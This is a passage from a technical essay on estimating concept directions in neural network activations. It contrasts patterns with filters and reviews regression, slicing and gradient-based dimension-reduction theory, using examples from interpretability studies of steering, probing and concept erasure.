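Even if J has a large null space, a researcher can get a unique vector by adding a condition, such as choosing the shortest vector that has a given effect on the outputs. The shortest vector is unique because it has no null-space component, which would add length without changing the linearised output.

Another option is to require the vector to lie in the span of natural activations. This excludes most random vectors. If Llama's activations vary mainly in 57 of 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector has on average 1.4% of its squared length in those dimensions. The difference of means and the covariance vector already meet the requirement. But the requirement doesn't guarantee a unique vector, because activations may vary naturally in ways that the later layers ignore. Activations also probably vary at least slightly in every direction, so the researcher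 has to decide how much variation counts.

Using several environments, such as emails, stories and medical questions, could also narrow the choice, because equivalent vectors would have to produce the same behaviour in all of them. In an earlier version of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared v with v plus a perpendicular vector on standard prompts, new topics, new genres and safety-related prompts. The effect sizes ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. They conclude that equivalence persists, since most of these effects are small, but all of them exceed the 0.2 cutoff used in the current version, which also reports effect sizes of about 0.7 for two traits on standard prompts. These results don't show that equivalence survives a change of environment or that variety removes it, because the vectors already differed on standard prompts.

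The most direct solution is to define the target as a statistical quantity, such as Cov(h, y), and then estimate it. This definition holds even if other vectors steer equally well, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the direction. Successful steering doesn't establish that either, as Venkatesh and Kurapath stress. Nor does successful detection, because a probe can decode a concept that the model doesn't rely on, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. The researcher also has to choose which quantity to estimate, since the covariance vector and the least-squares direction are both well defined but can point in very different directions.

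## The direction that reads a concept and the direction along which it moves

Brain researchers faced the choice between the covariance vector and the least-squares direction before people who study language models did. They record activity at many points in the brain, train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart, and look at which measuring points received large weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that these weights can be badly misleading. A surgeon who used them to locate a brain function could cut tissue unrelated to it. The same weights could safely be used in a device that reads a paralysed patient's intentions, because only the accuracy of the reading matters there.

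The surgeon needs what Haufe and colleagues call an activation pattern, and the device needs what they call an extraction filter. For a concept in a language model, the pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the filter is the direction a linear predictor uses to read the concept best.

Their simplest example shows how much the filter and the pattern can differ. One electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The signal reaches only the first electrode, so the pattern is (1, 0), even though the filter gives both electrodes weights of equal size.

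### Two regressions in opposite directions

The pattern comes from predicting the activation from the score. Write

h = h̄ + a(y − ȳ) + r,

where r is whatever the prediction misses, and choose the vector a that makes the average squared length of r as small as possible. This amounts to a separate one-variable regression for each coordinate of h. The slope for coordinate j is Cov(hⱼ, y)/Var(y), so

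a = c/Var(y),

and the pattern points along the covariance vector c.

The filter comes from regressing the score on all the activation's coordinates at once, which gives the least-squares vector w = Σ⁻¹c. The pattern and the filter point the same way only if c is an eigenvector of Σ, as it always is when activations vary equally in all directions.

Neither derivation depends on how many values y takes. Haufe and colleagues allow continuous targets, such as reaction times, as well as class labels. With a two-valued label, the pattern is the difference of means and the filter is Fisher's discriminant. Choosing between the pattern and the filter therefore means choosing whether to whiten, and someone who prefers the pattern can still use the grades. If the average activation moves along a straight line as the score rises, cutting the grades into two classes doesn't change the pattern or, therefore,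 the filter.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the score has variance 1 and

h = y·(1, 0) + (e₁, e₂),

where the noise terms e₁ and e₂ each have variance 1, have a covariance of 0.8 with each other, and are independent of y. Then c = (1, 0). The matrix Σ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 in the other two places, so

w = Σ⁻¹c = (1, −0.8)/1.36.

The filter lies 39 degrees from the pattern.

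Projecting h onto the pattern gives y + e₁. Half of this variance comes from y, so the projection explains 50% of the score's variance. Projecting h onto the filter (1, −0.8) gives y + e₁ − 0.8e₂. Because the two noise terms tend to rise and fall together, subtracting 0.8e₂ cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36, and the projection explains 1/1.36, or 73.5%, of the score's variance. The second coordinate contains no information about y by itself and helps only by cancelling noise.

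Haufe and colleagues give a similar example with two classes. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, but the best classifier gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first. The classifier's projection has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone.

### Getting a pattern from a fitted filter

Since w = Σ⁻¹c, multiplying a least-squares filter w by Σ gives the covariance vector c. Brain researchers often apply this transformation to other linear models. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses it to interpret the weights of linear support vector machine classifiers.

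For any weight vector w, Σw is the covariance between the activations and the predicted score w·h. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* applies the transformation to a graded target, a person's age, and notes that covariance with predicted age differs from correlation with actual age. The two agree in direction for exact least squares but not for ridge regression. In the two-dimensional example, transforming a ridge filter with λ = 1 gives a vector 13 degrees from the true pattern, on the opposite side from the filter. Someone who still has the activations and scores can avoid this error by computing c directly. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends using the transformed weights only for interpretation, because they may not be regularised well enough for prediction.

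### Continuum regression

The statisticians Stone and Brooks introduced a family of directions in 1990 that includes both the pattern and the filter. For a unit vector v, let R² be the squared correlation between the projection v·h and the score, and let V = vᵀΣv be the variance of the activations along v. Continuum regression chooses the v that maximises

R² · V^γ,

where γ ≥ 0 sets how much the variance counts. Because R² = (v·c)²/(V·Var(y)), this is the same as maximising (v·c)²·V^(γ−1). At γ = 0, only the correlation matters and the answer is least squares. At γ = 1, the variance drops out, and (v·c)² is largest when v points along c. As γ grows further, the direction turns towards the first principal component, which doesn't depend on the score at all.

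The table shows the directions for the two-dimensional example. Negative angles are on the filter's side of the pattern.

| γ | Angle from the pattern | Variance along the direction | Share of the score's variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (filter) | −39° | 0.83 | 74% |
| 0.5 | −18° | 1.43 | 63% |
| 1 (pattern) | 0° | 2.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 13° | 2.29 | 42% |
| very large (principal component) | 29° | 2.44 | 31% |

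Between γ = 0 and γ = 1, continuum regression gives the same directions as ridge regression. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that the best v points along (Σ + λI)⁻¹c with λ = γV/(1 − γ). Ridge regression with a positive penalty can only approach the pattern, but continuum regression can go past it, which makes it possible to test whether directions with even more variance work better than the pattern.

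### Making a network ignore a concept

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran such a test in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They wanted to train networks that do not rely on an unwanted concept. Suppose a network's output is a linear function β·h of the activation h. When the concept increases by one unit, the activation moves by the pattern a and the output changes by β·a, so the concept has no effect on the output exactly when β is perpendicular to a. Making β perpendicular to the filter doesn't achieve this. In the two-dimensional example, β = (0.8, 1) is perpendicular to the filter, but the output still rises by 0.8 for each unit of y.

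Their test uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In the training pictures, every water bird was on water and every land bird on land, so a classifier could label them correctly from the background alone. Fel and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from DINOv2, a pretrained image network that they kept fixed, and penalised the classifiers for relying on a chosen background direction, which they estimated from separate pictures that showed each bird on both backgrounds. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

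Penalising reliance on the difference-of-means direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90% for both a linear and a nonlinear classifier. Penalising reliance on the direction of a logistic probe's weights gave about 80%. When Fel and colleagues varied γ, full whitening gave the worst results, about 61% for the linear classifier and 63% for the nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, levelled off between about 1 and 2, and then fell. Near γ = 1.5, the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 percentage points better than it did with the difference of means, while the linear one did not improve.

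Fel and colleagues suggest that the whitened direction did badly because the penalty fell on coordinates where activations hardly vary, so the classifier could still use the high-variance ones. Sampling error probably contributed too, since they estimated the directions from 512 pictures and the activations have 384 coordinates, so the inverse of Σ must have been very noisy. The logistic probe is also a filter, but it did much better than the fully whitened direction. The difference between the pattern and a well-estimated filter may therefore be closer to 10 percentage points than to 30.

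In Sadeghi and Becker's steering tests on language models, any gain over the difference of means came from light whitening, with γ between 0 and 1. They tested no values of γ beyond the difference of means, so they could not have found an improvement there.

### Patterns in image classifiers

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared patterns and filters on similar corrections. In one case, they printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images used to train a skin-cancer classifier, so that it would learn to treat a timestamp as a sign of cancer. They then fine-tuned the classifier with a penalty on the squared slope of its output along a concept vector for timestamps. Afterward, they measured how much of the output's relevance, an estimate of each image region's contribution, fell on the timestamp.

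For VGG16, an older image network, the timestamp's share was 0.62 before the correction. Correcting with the weights (filters) of four kinds of linear model reduced it to between 0.54 and 0.60, and correcting with the pattern reduced it to 0.26. For adhesive bandages, which appeared in the original medical images, the share fell from 0.51 to between 0.43 and 0.50 with filters and to 0.31 with the pattern.

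The results in two other networks were weaker. In ResNet-18, the pattern reduced the timestamp's share only from 0.30 to 0.28, while every filter reduced it to 0.29. The pattern raised accuracy on timestamped images from 0.54 to 0.73, more than any filter did, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76. In a test with hand X-rays, where altered brightness was the misleading cue, three of the four filters gave ResNet-18 better accuracy on altered images than the pattern did.

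Pahde and colleagues also measured how well each vector matched the true concept direction, which they defined as the change in an image's activation when they added the concept to the image. The pattern matched this direction better than the filters did at every layer of VGG16 in all three datasets. This is nearly true by definition, because the pattern estimates the average of such changes. The filters were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

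Kim and colleagues test whether a small step along a concept activation vector raises a network's output. This test can mislead when the vector is a filter, as it usually is. In the two-dimensional example, suppose an output depends only on the second coordinate, which the concept does not affect. A unit step along the filter lowers this output by 0.62, so the test would wrongly indicate that the concept suppresses it. A step along the pattern leaves the output unchanged.

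To see whether this matters in practice, Pahde and colleagues used artificial birds in which one part, such as the beak or the wings, defined each class and the other parts were random. The networks had to rely on the defining part, so the test should have found a consistent effect. It did so in all three networks when it used patterns, but fully only in ResNet-18 when it used filters.

Erasing a concept also requires the pattern. In the two-dimensional example, projecting the activations onto the line perpendicular to the pattern leaves only the second coordinate, which contains no information about the score. Projecting out the filter instead leaves a coordinate that still explains 18% of the score's variance.

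All of these experiments used two-valued labels, and Pahde and colleagues leave other labels to future work. Their formula for the pattern divides the covariance between activation and label by the variance of the label, and it works without changes for graded scores.

### When the pattern doesn't control behaviour

A pattern shows how activations move with a concept, but that movement may not affect the model's output. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that exist and things that don't, such as the capital of Norlandia. A linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, but the model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

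The researchers built a refusal direction from the model's output weights, which determine how an activation raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. They averaged the weights of tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "cannot", and subtracted the average for tokens that begin a compliant answer, such as "Yes". They built a detection direction the same way, contrasting cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones. The detection direction also separated real from invented things almost perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.12 (an angle of 83 degrees). Across four models, the cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

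This small positive cosine may come largely from the choice of tokens, though Galeone and colleagues treat it as a stable property of the models. "I" is on the positive side of both contrasts, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on the positive side of one and the negative side of the other. If the weight vectors for different tokens were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

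Patterns can also fail to control refusal. Galeone and colleagues also computed a pattern, the difference of means between questions about invented things and questions about real things. It had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, and adding it made the model refuse less often. One reason may be that the labels described the questions, while the researchers wanted to change the model's behaviour. A pattern for refusal would need labels for refusal, such as how often the model declines each question.

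Steering with the detection direction turned 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible inventions, with 30 questions of each kind. The model made one new error on 55 questions about real things. This test compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In an earlier trial with 20 invented things, the model refused 90% of the time with the rotated direction and 85% with the original one, a difference of one question.

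Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the detection and control directions does not predict whether a behaviour is easy to steer. They could stop the model from wrapping its output in formatting marks by adding a direction built from its output weights, even though this direction was nearly perpendicular to the one they obtained from activations with and without the marks.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* offers evidence that detecting a concept and producing output can depend on different parts of a model's computation. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which features of Gemma 2 2B raised a probe's score and which determined the next token. Removing the features that served only a toxicity probe lowered its average score from 103 to 41 without changing the next token on any prompt. For each of four concepts, removing the features that served only the next token changed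 that token in 92% to 100% of cases and barely affected the probe. Some of this separation is expected because these features were selected for serving only one purpose. Removing the features that served both purposes lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed the next token in 38% of cases.

### Choosing between them

The filter is the natural choice for detection, as Pahde and colleagues acknowledge, but its advantage depends on new activations having the same correlations as the training data. If the two noise terms in the example were uncorrelated in new texts, the filter would explain 38% of the score's variance, while the pattern would still explain 50%. A monitor for unfamiliar kinds of text might therefore do better with less whitening than cross-validation on the original texts would select.

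The pattern is the right direction for testing whether a network relies on a concept, training it not to, or erasing the concept, because all three tasks concern what happens when the concept changes. A sparse autoencoder supplies both kinds of direction, with encoder weights that read each feature from the activation and decoder vectors that write it back. Fel and colleagues recommend the encoder weights for detecting a concept and the decoder vectors for specifying a concept to change.

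The choice for steering is less clear because it depends on how the later layers read the activation. If they read the two-dimensional example exactly as the filter does, a unit step along the filter has 28% more effect than a unit step along the pattern. If they read it with weights β = (1, 1.5), a unit step along the pattern raises the result by 1, while a unit step along the filter lowers it by 0.16. A researcher who can't measure β is safer with the pattern, by Belrose's worst-case argument, and the difference of means steered better than a probe in AxBench.

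The case for the pattern assumes that, in the data used to estimate it, the concept varies independently of everything else that moves the activations. If a is the true effect of the concept on the activation and r contains every other influence, then

c = Var(y)a + Cov(r, y).

The covariance vector is guaranteed to point along a only if the second term is zero. Fel and colleagues met this condition by showing each bird on both backgrounds. Researchers usually can't do the same when the label scores a model's behaviour, because nobody can change only the entropy of a model's answers to a question. If harmful answers also tend to be longer, Cov(r, y) includes the effect of length. The filter can still predict the score well on new answers with the same mixture of harm and length, even though it partly reads length.

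## What the theorems on regression and slicing guarantee

Least squares fits a linear function, but few graded scores are linear in the activation. A judge's ratings stop at 5, for example, and entropy can't fall below zero. A regression can still find the right direction even if the score isn't linear, and between the 1970s and the early 1990s statisticians proved under what conditions this happens.

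### One direction and an unknown function

In a single-index model, the score depends on the activation through one projection:

y = f(β·h, ε).

Here β is an unknown vector, f is an unknown function, and ε is noise that is independent of h. The function may bend, level off or jump. Because f can be any function, the data can determine only the line along which β lies, not the length of β.

The main assumption is a linearity condition on the activations. If we group texts by their value of β·h and average the activations in each group, the averages must move along a straight line as β·h rises. Formally, for every vector b, the expected value of b·h given β·h must be a linear function of β·h. Normal distributions meet this condition for every β, as do all elliptically symmetric distributions, whose surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids of the same shape.

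The proof takes a few lines. Measure h from its mean and write t = β·h. If the expected activation given t is linear in t, it must equal the least-squares prediction of h from t:

E[h | t] = Σβ · t / Var(t).

The score depends only on t and ε, and ε contains no information about h. We can therefore replace h by E[h | t] when we compute the covariance vector:

c = E[h y] = E[E[h | t] y] = Σβ · Cov(t, y) / Var(t).

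Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives

Σ⁻¹c = β · Cov(t, y) / Var(t).

The least-squares vector therefore lies along β for any f, as long as the score has nonzero covariance with t. Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, credits this result to David Brillinger's papers of 1977 and 1983.

*Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) extended this result to any regression that minimises an average loss L(a + b·h, y) that is convex in the prediction, which includes logistic regression. Among examples with the same t and ε, the score is fixed and b·h averages to a multiple of t. By Jensen's inequality, replacing b·h with that average cannot raise the expected loss, so some multiple of β does at least as well as any other b. The theorem also requires the expected loss to have a minimum. In logistic regression, the loss has no minimum when a linear boundary separates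 the classes perfectly, because scaling up the separating weights always lowers it.

### What cutting the score changes

Now cut the score in two at a threshold. The new label still depends only on t and ε, so the same proof applies. With unlimited data, the four estimators therefore have only two targets:

- The covariance vector and the difference of means both lie along Σβ, which is the pattern.
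- Least squares and Fisher's discriminant both lie along β, which is the filter.

Under these assumptions, keeping the grades can make the estimate more precise but can't change the direction being estimated. Whitening changes that direction unless β is an eigenvector of Σ.

Partial whitening generally recovers neither β nor Σβ. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes for states such as wellbeing and interest by dividing each coordinate of the difference of means by that coordinate's variance within the two groups. This equals Fisher's discriminant if the coordinates are uncorrelated within the groups. If the coordinates all have the same variance, it does no whitening, however correlated they are.

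Researchers can also use this result to test the assumptions. If they cut the same scores at several thresholds, the differences of means should be parallel apart from sampling noise. In the earlier example of five harmfulness ratings, different cuts gave directions between 28 and 58 degrees from the first axis. With plenty of data, a gap that large would mean that the score depends on more than one projection or that the linearity condition fails.

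The theorem doesn't fix the sign of the vector. Suppose t is standard normal and the score is y = t³ − 3t. Then Cov(t, y) = E[t⁴] − 3E[t²] = 0, so least squares gives a zero vector. The difference of means points along Σβ if the score is cut at 3, but in the opposite direction if it is cut at 0. Neither the zero vector nor the reversal can occur if the score always rises with t, because t then has a positive covariance with the score and with any binary label made by cutting it.

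### Several directions

When a score depends on several projections of the activations, the data can identify only the subspace that the projection vectors span. A function of t₁ and t₂ is also a function of t₁ + t₂ and t₁ − t₂, so both pairs fit the data equally well. The smallest subspace that captures the score's dependence on the activations, called the central subspace, is unique under mild conditions, for instance when the activations have a density that is positive on an open convex region. The null-space argument doesn't contradict this uniqueness, because it concerns what one can infer from a steered model's outputs.

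Cook and Li (2002), in *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression*, also define a central mean subspace, the smallest subspace that determines the average score. It can be smaller than the central subspace. Suppose a judge's average rating depends only on how malicious an answer is, but the ratings vary more for ironic answers. The central subspace then includes both malice and irony, because both affect the distribution of ratings, while the central mean subspace includes only malice.

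Cook and Li prove that, under the linearity condition, least squares and logistic regression each give a vector in the central mean subspace of the label they are fitted to, however many dimensions that subspace has. Each method gives only one vector, so if the score depends on two projections, the vector is some mixture of their directions.

A one-to-one rescaling of the scores leaves the central subspace unchanged but can change the central mean subspace. Cutting the scores at a threshold can also change the central mean subspace. The share of ratings above 3 depends on both the average rating and the spread, so irony helps determine the average label after a cut at 3. However, a cut can't add directions from outside the original central subspace, as *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* (2018) points out for slicing in general.

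### Li's theorem on slicing

Sliced inverse regression (SIR) averages the activations within slices of the score. Li's theorem concerns the curve that the average activation E[h | y] traces as the score changes. If the score depends on k projections and the linearity condition holds for all of them jointly, then

E[h | y] − E[h] lies in the span of Σβ₁, …, Σβₖ for every y.

The proof again replaces h by its expected value given the projections. A slice mean is an average of these expected values, so multiplying its deviation from the overall mean by Σ⁻¹ gives a vector in the central subspace. With unlimited data, every direction that SIR finds therefore lies in this subspace.

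SIR may still miss part of the subspace. It recovers all k directions only if the slice means vary in k dimensions, which statisticians call the coverage condition. Since H slice means can vary in at most H − 1 dimensions, a two-valued label gives only one direction, Fisher's discriminant.

Reducing a graded score to a yes-or-no label is therefore harmless when only one direction matters, but when several do, it makes them harder to recover. If an answer counts as harmful only when it is both malicious and specific, the label depends on two projections, but the means of its two slices can reveal only one direction. *Dimension Reduction in Binary Response Regression* (Cook and Lee, 1999) studies methods for two-valued labels that also use the covariance matrices of the two groups, which can reveal more directions.

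Even when the slice means vary in enough dimensions, the later directions can be hard to estimate. Li simulated scores that depended on two of ten normally distributed coordinates, with 400 examples and ten slices. The first estimated direction had an average squared correlation of 0.89 to 0.96 with the best-matching combination of the true directions. For the second direction, the average was 0.80 to 0.88 at low noise and about 0.55 when the noise doubled. Using 5 or 20 slices instead of ten made little difference.

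Li also gives a significance test for directions beyond the first K when activations are normally distributed. The test statistic has a chi-squared distribution with (d − K)(H − K − 1) degrees of freedom. With two slices and K = 1, there are zero degrees of freedom, so the slice means of a two-valued label contain no evidence about a second direction.

### Entropy can hide the belief axis

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and represents its belief along one axis, so that t = β·h is the log-odds of "yes". The probability of "yes" is then p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If we sample many answers and compute their entropy, the result is an even function of t, with the same value at t and −t.

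| Log-odds t | Probability of "yes" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

Suppose the data contain equally many questions at each of these five values, and the other coordinates vary independently of t. The linearity condition then holds and the score depends on a single projection, but Cov(t, y) = 0. The covariance vector, the least-squares coefficient vector and the difference of means are all zero, and SIR finds no direction because the slice means are all equal, as in the partisanship example.

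In practice the estimate is never exactly zero. Rescaling it to length one hides how small it was, so the researcher gets a unit vector that reflects only sampling noise.

A lopsided set of questions is worse, because the fit then produces a misleading direction. If the questions at t = −4 are removed, the model leans towards "yes" overall, the correlation between t and entropy becomes −0.60, and the fitted "uncertainty direction" points towards "no". This direction predicts entropy fairly well on these questions, but it would rank the questions backwards on a set that leans towards "no". Writing each question in both a positive and a negative form makes t roughly symmetric and removes the spurious direction, but the fit still misses the belief axis.

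Linear methods can still find an uncertainty direction if the network also computes a separate coordinate u that is high whenever uncertainty is high, regardless of which answer the network favors. The average of u given t is then curved, which violates the linearity condition, and least squares returns the u axis even if the entropy depends only on t. In *Nonlinear Confounding in High-Dimensional Regression* (1997), Li calls such curved relations among predictors nonlinear confounding. They are usually a problem, but here the violation is useful because anyone who wants to detect uncertainty would prefer u to the belief axis.

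### Second moments

The slices in the entropy example have the same mean, but the variance of t differs between them. It is 16 among the questions with the lowest entropy, 4 in the middle slice and 0 among those with the highest, compared with 8 overall. Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE), which Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg proposed in 1991, uses such differences.

1. Whiten the activations so that their covariance is the identity matrix I.
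2. Compute the covariance matrix C of the activations within each slice.
3. Average the matrices (I − C)² over the slices, weighted by each slice's share of the examples.
4. Take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and convert them back to the original coordinates.

In whitened units, the three variances of t become 2, 0.5 and 0, with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The eigenvalue for the belief axis is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. Every other direction has the same variance in all slices, so its eigenvalue is 0. SAVE finds the belief axis, and a monitor could then flag a question as uncertain when β·h is close to the value for even odds. Two slices would be enough, because high-entropy and low-entropy questions still differ in the variance of t.

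Another method, principal Hessian directions, uses the grades without slicing. It averages the matrices (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ, each weighted by the example's centred score, much as the covariance vector averages activations with the same weights. It can find the direction when y is an even function of t, but it misses y = t³ when t is symmetrically distributed, because the contributions from positive and negative t cancel.

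These methods make stronger assumptions about the activations. SAVE requires both the linearity condition and a constant covariance of h given the relevant projections. Luo and Guo (2023) note in *Adjusting inverse regression for predictors with clustered distribution* that researchers often assume both conditions for every possible subspace because the relevant one is unknown beforehand, and that the activations must then be normally distributed.

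Varying activation lengths are enough to break the constant-variance condition. If activations are elliptically symmetric but some are much longer than others, questions with extreme values of t tend to have long activations. All their coordinates then vary more, including irrelevant ones, and SAVE would give those irrelevant directions positive eigenvalues. Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, avoid this problem by separating each input's length from its direction. For any spherically symmetric distribution, they give a method based on second moments that can recover β when the first moment has no signal, as with an even function. A researcher could approximate these conditions by whitening the activations and then dividing each one by its length, if the whitened distribution is close to spherical.

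### Gradients of the true function

Gradient methods can recover the whole central mean subspace without the linearity condition. Let g(h) be the average score at activation h, and suppose it depends on h only through k projections, so that g(h) = f(Uᵀh) for a d × k matrix U with independent columns. By the chain rule, ∇g = U∇f, so every gradient lies in the span of U's columns. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

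E[∇g∇gᵀ] = U E[∇f∇fᵀ] Uᵀ.

Its range is the whole span unless E[∇f∇fᵀ] has a null vector. A null vector would mean f doesn't change in some direction, so fewer than k projections would be enough. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023) stress in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* that this argument requires no special relation between the subspace and the input distribution.

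In the entropy example, the slope is f′(t) = −t·p(1 − p)/ln 2. As in the partisanship example, the slope averages to zero but its square does not. The AGOP is E[f′(t)²]ββᵀ, so its top eigenvector is β, without any whitening. A researcher who wants the pattern still has to multiply β by Σ.

In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole and colleagues recommend their AGOP method when the score is a nonlinear function of a projection or depends on more than one projection. Nonlinearity alone is a weak reason to use it. A linear model can't fit a curved function, but by Brillinger's result it can still find the direction unless the score's covariance with t is zero.

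All this assumes that we know g. If we use a fitted predictor instead, its AGOP contains only the directions the predictor has learned to use. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analyses kernel ridge regression when every coordinate of the input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability and the true function is a polynomial of a few projections of the input. If n is well above dᵖ but well below dᵖ⁺¹, the fit learns roughly the part of the polynomial up to degree p. The fitted AGOP then recovers the subspace if that part varies in every relevant direction.

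A fitted model can therefore recover the direction long before it predicts accurately. In simulations with 100 coordinates, Zhu and colleagues used a score that combined a linear term with a fourth-degree term. The fitted AGOP recovered the direction while the prediction error was still large, because the linear term was enough to reveal it.

Under the same theorem, a predictor trained on fewer than d² examples learns only the linear part of the target function, so the AGOP gives a single vector. The theorem requires more than d² examples, or about 17 million when d is 4,096, to find a second direction or the axis of an even function. Real activations vary mainly in far fewer dimensions, so the number needed may be much smaller.

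The theorem also requires that no single coordinate contain too much of the subspace. If β lay along one coordinate, t would always be +1 or −1, so an even function of t, such as t², would be constant, leaving nothing to learn from. The theorem's smoothness assumption excludes the Laplace kernel, which Beaglehole and colleagues used, although Zhu and colleagues included it in their simulations. Zhu and colleagues also prove that one update of a recursive feature machine stretches the relevant directions relative to the rest, but how much this improves the second fit is still only conjectured.

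### Stein's identity

If activations are not elliptically symmetric but we know their density p(h), we can correct for their shape. Define S(h) = −∇ log p(h). Integration by parts gives Stein's identity, E[g(h)S(h)] = E[∇g(h)], for smooth g that doesn't grow too fast. In a single-index model with average score f(β·h), this becomes

E[y S(h)] = E[f′(β·h)] β.

If the activations are normally distributed, S(h) = Σ⁻¹(h − h̄), so the left side of Stein's identity is the least-squares vector Σ⁻¹c. Least squares is therefore the special case of the identity for a normal density, and its weights equal the average gradient.

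The identity doesn't help with the entropy example, because the average slope there is still zero. *Kernel Single-Index Bandits* (Arya, Bhattacharjee and Sriperumbudur, 2026) uses it to estimate β, assuming a non-zero average slope and a known S, and leaves the case of an estimated S to future work. Yuan and colleagues apply the identity to many local averages of the gradient and combine their outer products. This recovers the whole central mean subspace, including when the function is even, but they also assume a known density. Nobody knows the density of a language model's activations, and estimating it in thousands of dimensions may be harder than finding β.

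### Do activations meet the conditions?

The best argument that activations nearly satisfy the linearity condition comes from high-dimensional geometry. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1984 that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are close to normal. Hall and Li used this idea in 1993 to argue that the condition holds approximately for most vectors β when there are many coordinates. Small departures from the condition should also cause little error. Duan and Li (1991), in *Slicing Regression*, bound the error for one direction and find that it is small when the distribution is nearly elliptical.

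But a concept direction isn't a random draw from all directions. Luo and Guo point out that Hall and Li's result assumes β is drawn from a continuous distribution, and that it often doesn't apply when only a few coordinates matter. Training may well produce directions along which activations fall into groups, and researchers tend to study concepts that separate texts clearly. Language model activations also often have a few coordinates far larger than the rest. If one coordinate accounts for most of the variance, most projections follow its distribution instead of averaging over many coordinates.

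Regression can return the wrong direction when the data are clustered. Suppose answers come from three topics, and two coordinates measure danger and technical vocabulary. Baking answers are at (0, 0), lock-picking answers at (1, 0) and explosives answers at (2, 1), with little scatter within each topic. The harm rating depends only on danger and levels off, so it is 0 for baking and 1 for the other two. Danger minus vocabulary matches the rating for all three topics, so least squares returns a vector close to (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the correct direction, (1, 0). This vector wrongly implies that technical vocabulary makes an answer less harmful.

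This error occurs only when the activations form clusters and the average score is a curved function of them. If the average score were linear in the activations, least squares would recover β whatever their distribution. Luo and Guo cite a similar result for their more general family of methods, in which a correct model of either the score or the activations is enough. Stretching a rating scale so that it doesn't level off can therefore help as much as making the activations closer to normally distributed.

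The usual remedies for clusters treat each one separately. Li suggests removing outliers and separating clusters before the analysis. Luo and Guo fit a mixture distribution and require the linearity condition only within each component. Stein's identity leads to much the same procedure. With well-separated normal clusters, S(h) is approximately the whitened deviation of h from its cluster's centre, so E[y S(h)] is a weighted average of the within-topic regressions. In the three-topic example, this average points along the danger direction.

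Researchers can partly check the linearity condition without new labels. After estimating β, they can run SIR on a large set of activations, using the projection β·h in place of the score. If the condition holds, the slice means lie on a straight line and SIR finds only one direction. A clear second direction shows that the condition fails. Passing is weaker evidence because the check relies on the estimated β, which may be wrong. In the three-topic example, the wrong vector would pass because lock-picking and explosives answers have the same projection onto it.

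One can also assume that f never decreases and fit it together with β. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* that earlier algorithms do this efficiently for any distribution of inputs on the unit ball, provided that f has no abrupt changes and the label noise averages to zero. Their own algorithm tolerates arbitrarily corrupted labels but requires normally distributed inputs. Both guarantees concern prediction error, not the direction. In the three-topic example, "danger minus vocabulary" predicts the ratings almost perfectly even though it mixes vocabulary into the direction.

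### No theorem here is about cause

These results all describe the joint distribution of activations and scores. If people rate how dangerous a text is, the ratings can follow a single-index model exactly even if the network's later layers don't use β·h. We could then recover β perfectly and still not know what adding it to the activations would do.

Steering provides separate evidence, but it needs a control. Martorell and Bianchi asked eight models to rate their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9. At the token where the model begins its answer, the probe's reading was significantly and positively associated with the rating in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Steering along the probe's direction significantly shifted the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32. In the two smallest Llama models, they also steered along 20 random directions of the same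 length, and only four of the eight probe directions had a larger effect than every random one.

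## How many labelled examples each estimator needs

Converting graded scores to two classes makes the estimated direction less precise, even when the target direction stays the same. This matters because most researchers have only a few hundred labelled examples.

### What a cut costs

Suppose the average activation moves along a straight line as the score y rises, so that

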